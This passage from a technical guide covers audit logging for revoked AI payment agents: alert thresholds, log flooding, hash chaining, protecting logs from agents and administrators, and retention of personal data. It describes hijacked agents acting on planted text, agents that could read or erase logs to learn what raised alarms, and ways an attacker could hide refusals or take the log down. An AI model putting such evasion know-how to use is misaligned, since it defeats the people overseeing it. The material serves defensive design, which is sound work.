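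Some patterns deserve an alarm sooner than others:

| Pattern | Possible innocent cause | When to alert someone |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to end another agent's or a person's session | The model chose the wrong tool | On the first attempt |
| An agent tries to end its own session, against company rules | A developer left a logout tool in the harness | On the second attempt, or at once if several agents try it |
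| Someone uses a revoked token from a new address | The harness restarted on another machine | On the first attempt |
| A caller names many agents that don't exist | A script has an old list | After about five |
| One credential stops many agents | A real emergency | When it reaches the company's limit |
| A revoked agent gets a new grant within minutes | Dana assumed the block was an error | At once, if the inquiry is still open |
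| A server stops sending log entries | A quiet night | After one missed test message |

These thresholds are starting points that a company would have to adjust to its own traffic. The second row depends on comparing agents. One attempt at logging out may be a software bug, but if six agents try it within ten minutes, they have probably read the same planted text. The authorization server doesn't record what the agents read, so the investigator needs the request identifiers to find the matching entries in the harnesses' logs.

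Refusals can also fill the log. An agent that retries a revoked token four times a second produces 14,400 refusals an hour. The service can log the first in full and then write one entry a minute with a count, starting a new full entry if the address or the target changes. To hide an important refusal among thousands, an attacker would then have to match the others in both address and target.

The log still can't show when an agent is acting in Dana's browser, because the server records the agent's requests as hers. Okta's *CaepSessionRevokedEvent* documents a version of the CAEP event that adds the session's current and last known address and browser, but these would be the same whether Dana or the agent clicked. Only a check outside the browser, such as the hardware key in Ruth's record, can distinguish Dana from the agent.

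### Keeping the log out of reach

A hijacked agent that could edit the log could erase the record of its last eight payments. An administrator might also want to alter the log. She might stop the agent that checks bank details, let a fraudulent payment through and then delete the entry for the revocation, or she might want to hide an embarrassing mistake. Honest administrators benefit from a log they can't change, because nobody can then accuse them of changing it.

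According to STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, NIST's catalogue requires organisations to protect both the records and the logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. Open Security Architecture notes that the duty to alert is new in the current revision. A stricter option in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* is to store the records on a physically different system, so that someone who breaks into the authorization server doesn't also control its log. Zhu and colleagues add that an agent's credentials must never be enough to read the log. An agent that could read it might learn which of its actions raised an alarm.

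The log should also record every change to the setting that determines what gets logged. According to Open Security Architecture, NIST's control on generating records lets chosen staff select which event types each component logs. If Ruth were one of them, she could turn off the logging of revocations, stop an agent, and turn the logging back on, without altering any entries. Someone else should control that setting.

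Zhu and colleagues suggest hash chaining to make tampering visible. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing Thursday's entry changes its hash and breaks the link to the next. But someone with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash, or delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks correct. The company can guard against both by sending the latest hash to a separate system every minute. A forger would then have to alter that copy too, or limit the changes to entries less than a minute old.

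When the log is unavailable, the authorization server should still carry out the revocation, keep the entry locally and forward it once the log returns. Refusing to act without a record is sensible for payments, but if the server applied the same rule to revocations, an attacker could protect a hijacked agent by taking down the log. Restoring an agent's access is less urgent and can wait until the log is working again.

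### How long to keep the records

The log also contains a lot of personal information. Ruth's record shows when she was working and where she logged in, and a reader could take its reason text to suggest that Dana did something wrong. NIST's text lists personal information in logs among the things to protect. A company that kept every detail forever would build a history of its employees' movements, most of which investigators would never need.

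Deleting everything after 90 days would be too soon, since a supplier may dispute a payment months later. Some fields need to be kept longer than others. Network addresses and browser details are most useful while the company is looking for an intruder, so it might keep them for six months and extend that for any open case. It should keep the fields for the agent, grant, principal, administrator, reason code, times and results for as long as anyone can dispute what the agent did. Free text is the hardest to set a period for in advance. Administrators can make this easier by writing "payments to a new account" and leaving out their theories about who was to blame.

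Deletion conflicts with hash chaining, because removing an address from an old entry breaks the chain just as a forgery would. The server can avoid this by storing the personal details separately and including only their hash in the chained entry. When the company deletes the details, the hash remains and the chain stays valid. But an office has few network addresses, and anyone could hash them all to find the deleted one. To prevent this, the server should add a long random value to the details before hashing them, and delete that value along with the details.

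Dana should also be able to find out why her agent stopped, without access to the whole log. CAEP has separate reason fields for administrators and users, which suit this purpose. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples, the administrator's text gives a policy name and a case number, while the user's text is "Access attempt from multiple regions." The company might tell Dana that it stopped her agent after unusual payments and that she can contact Ruth's team. If the company suspected Dana herself, it might delay this message until the inquiry ended, and the log should record who decided on the delay.
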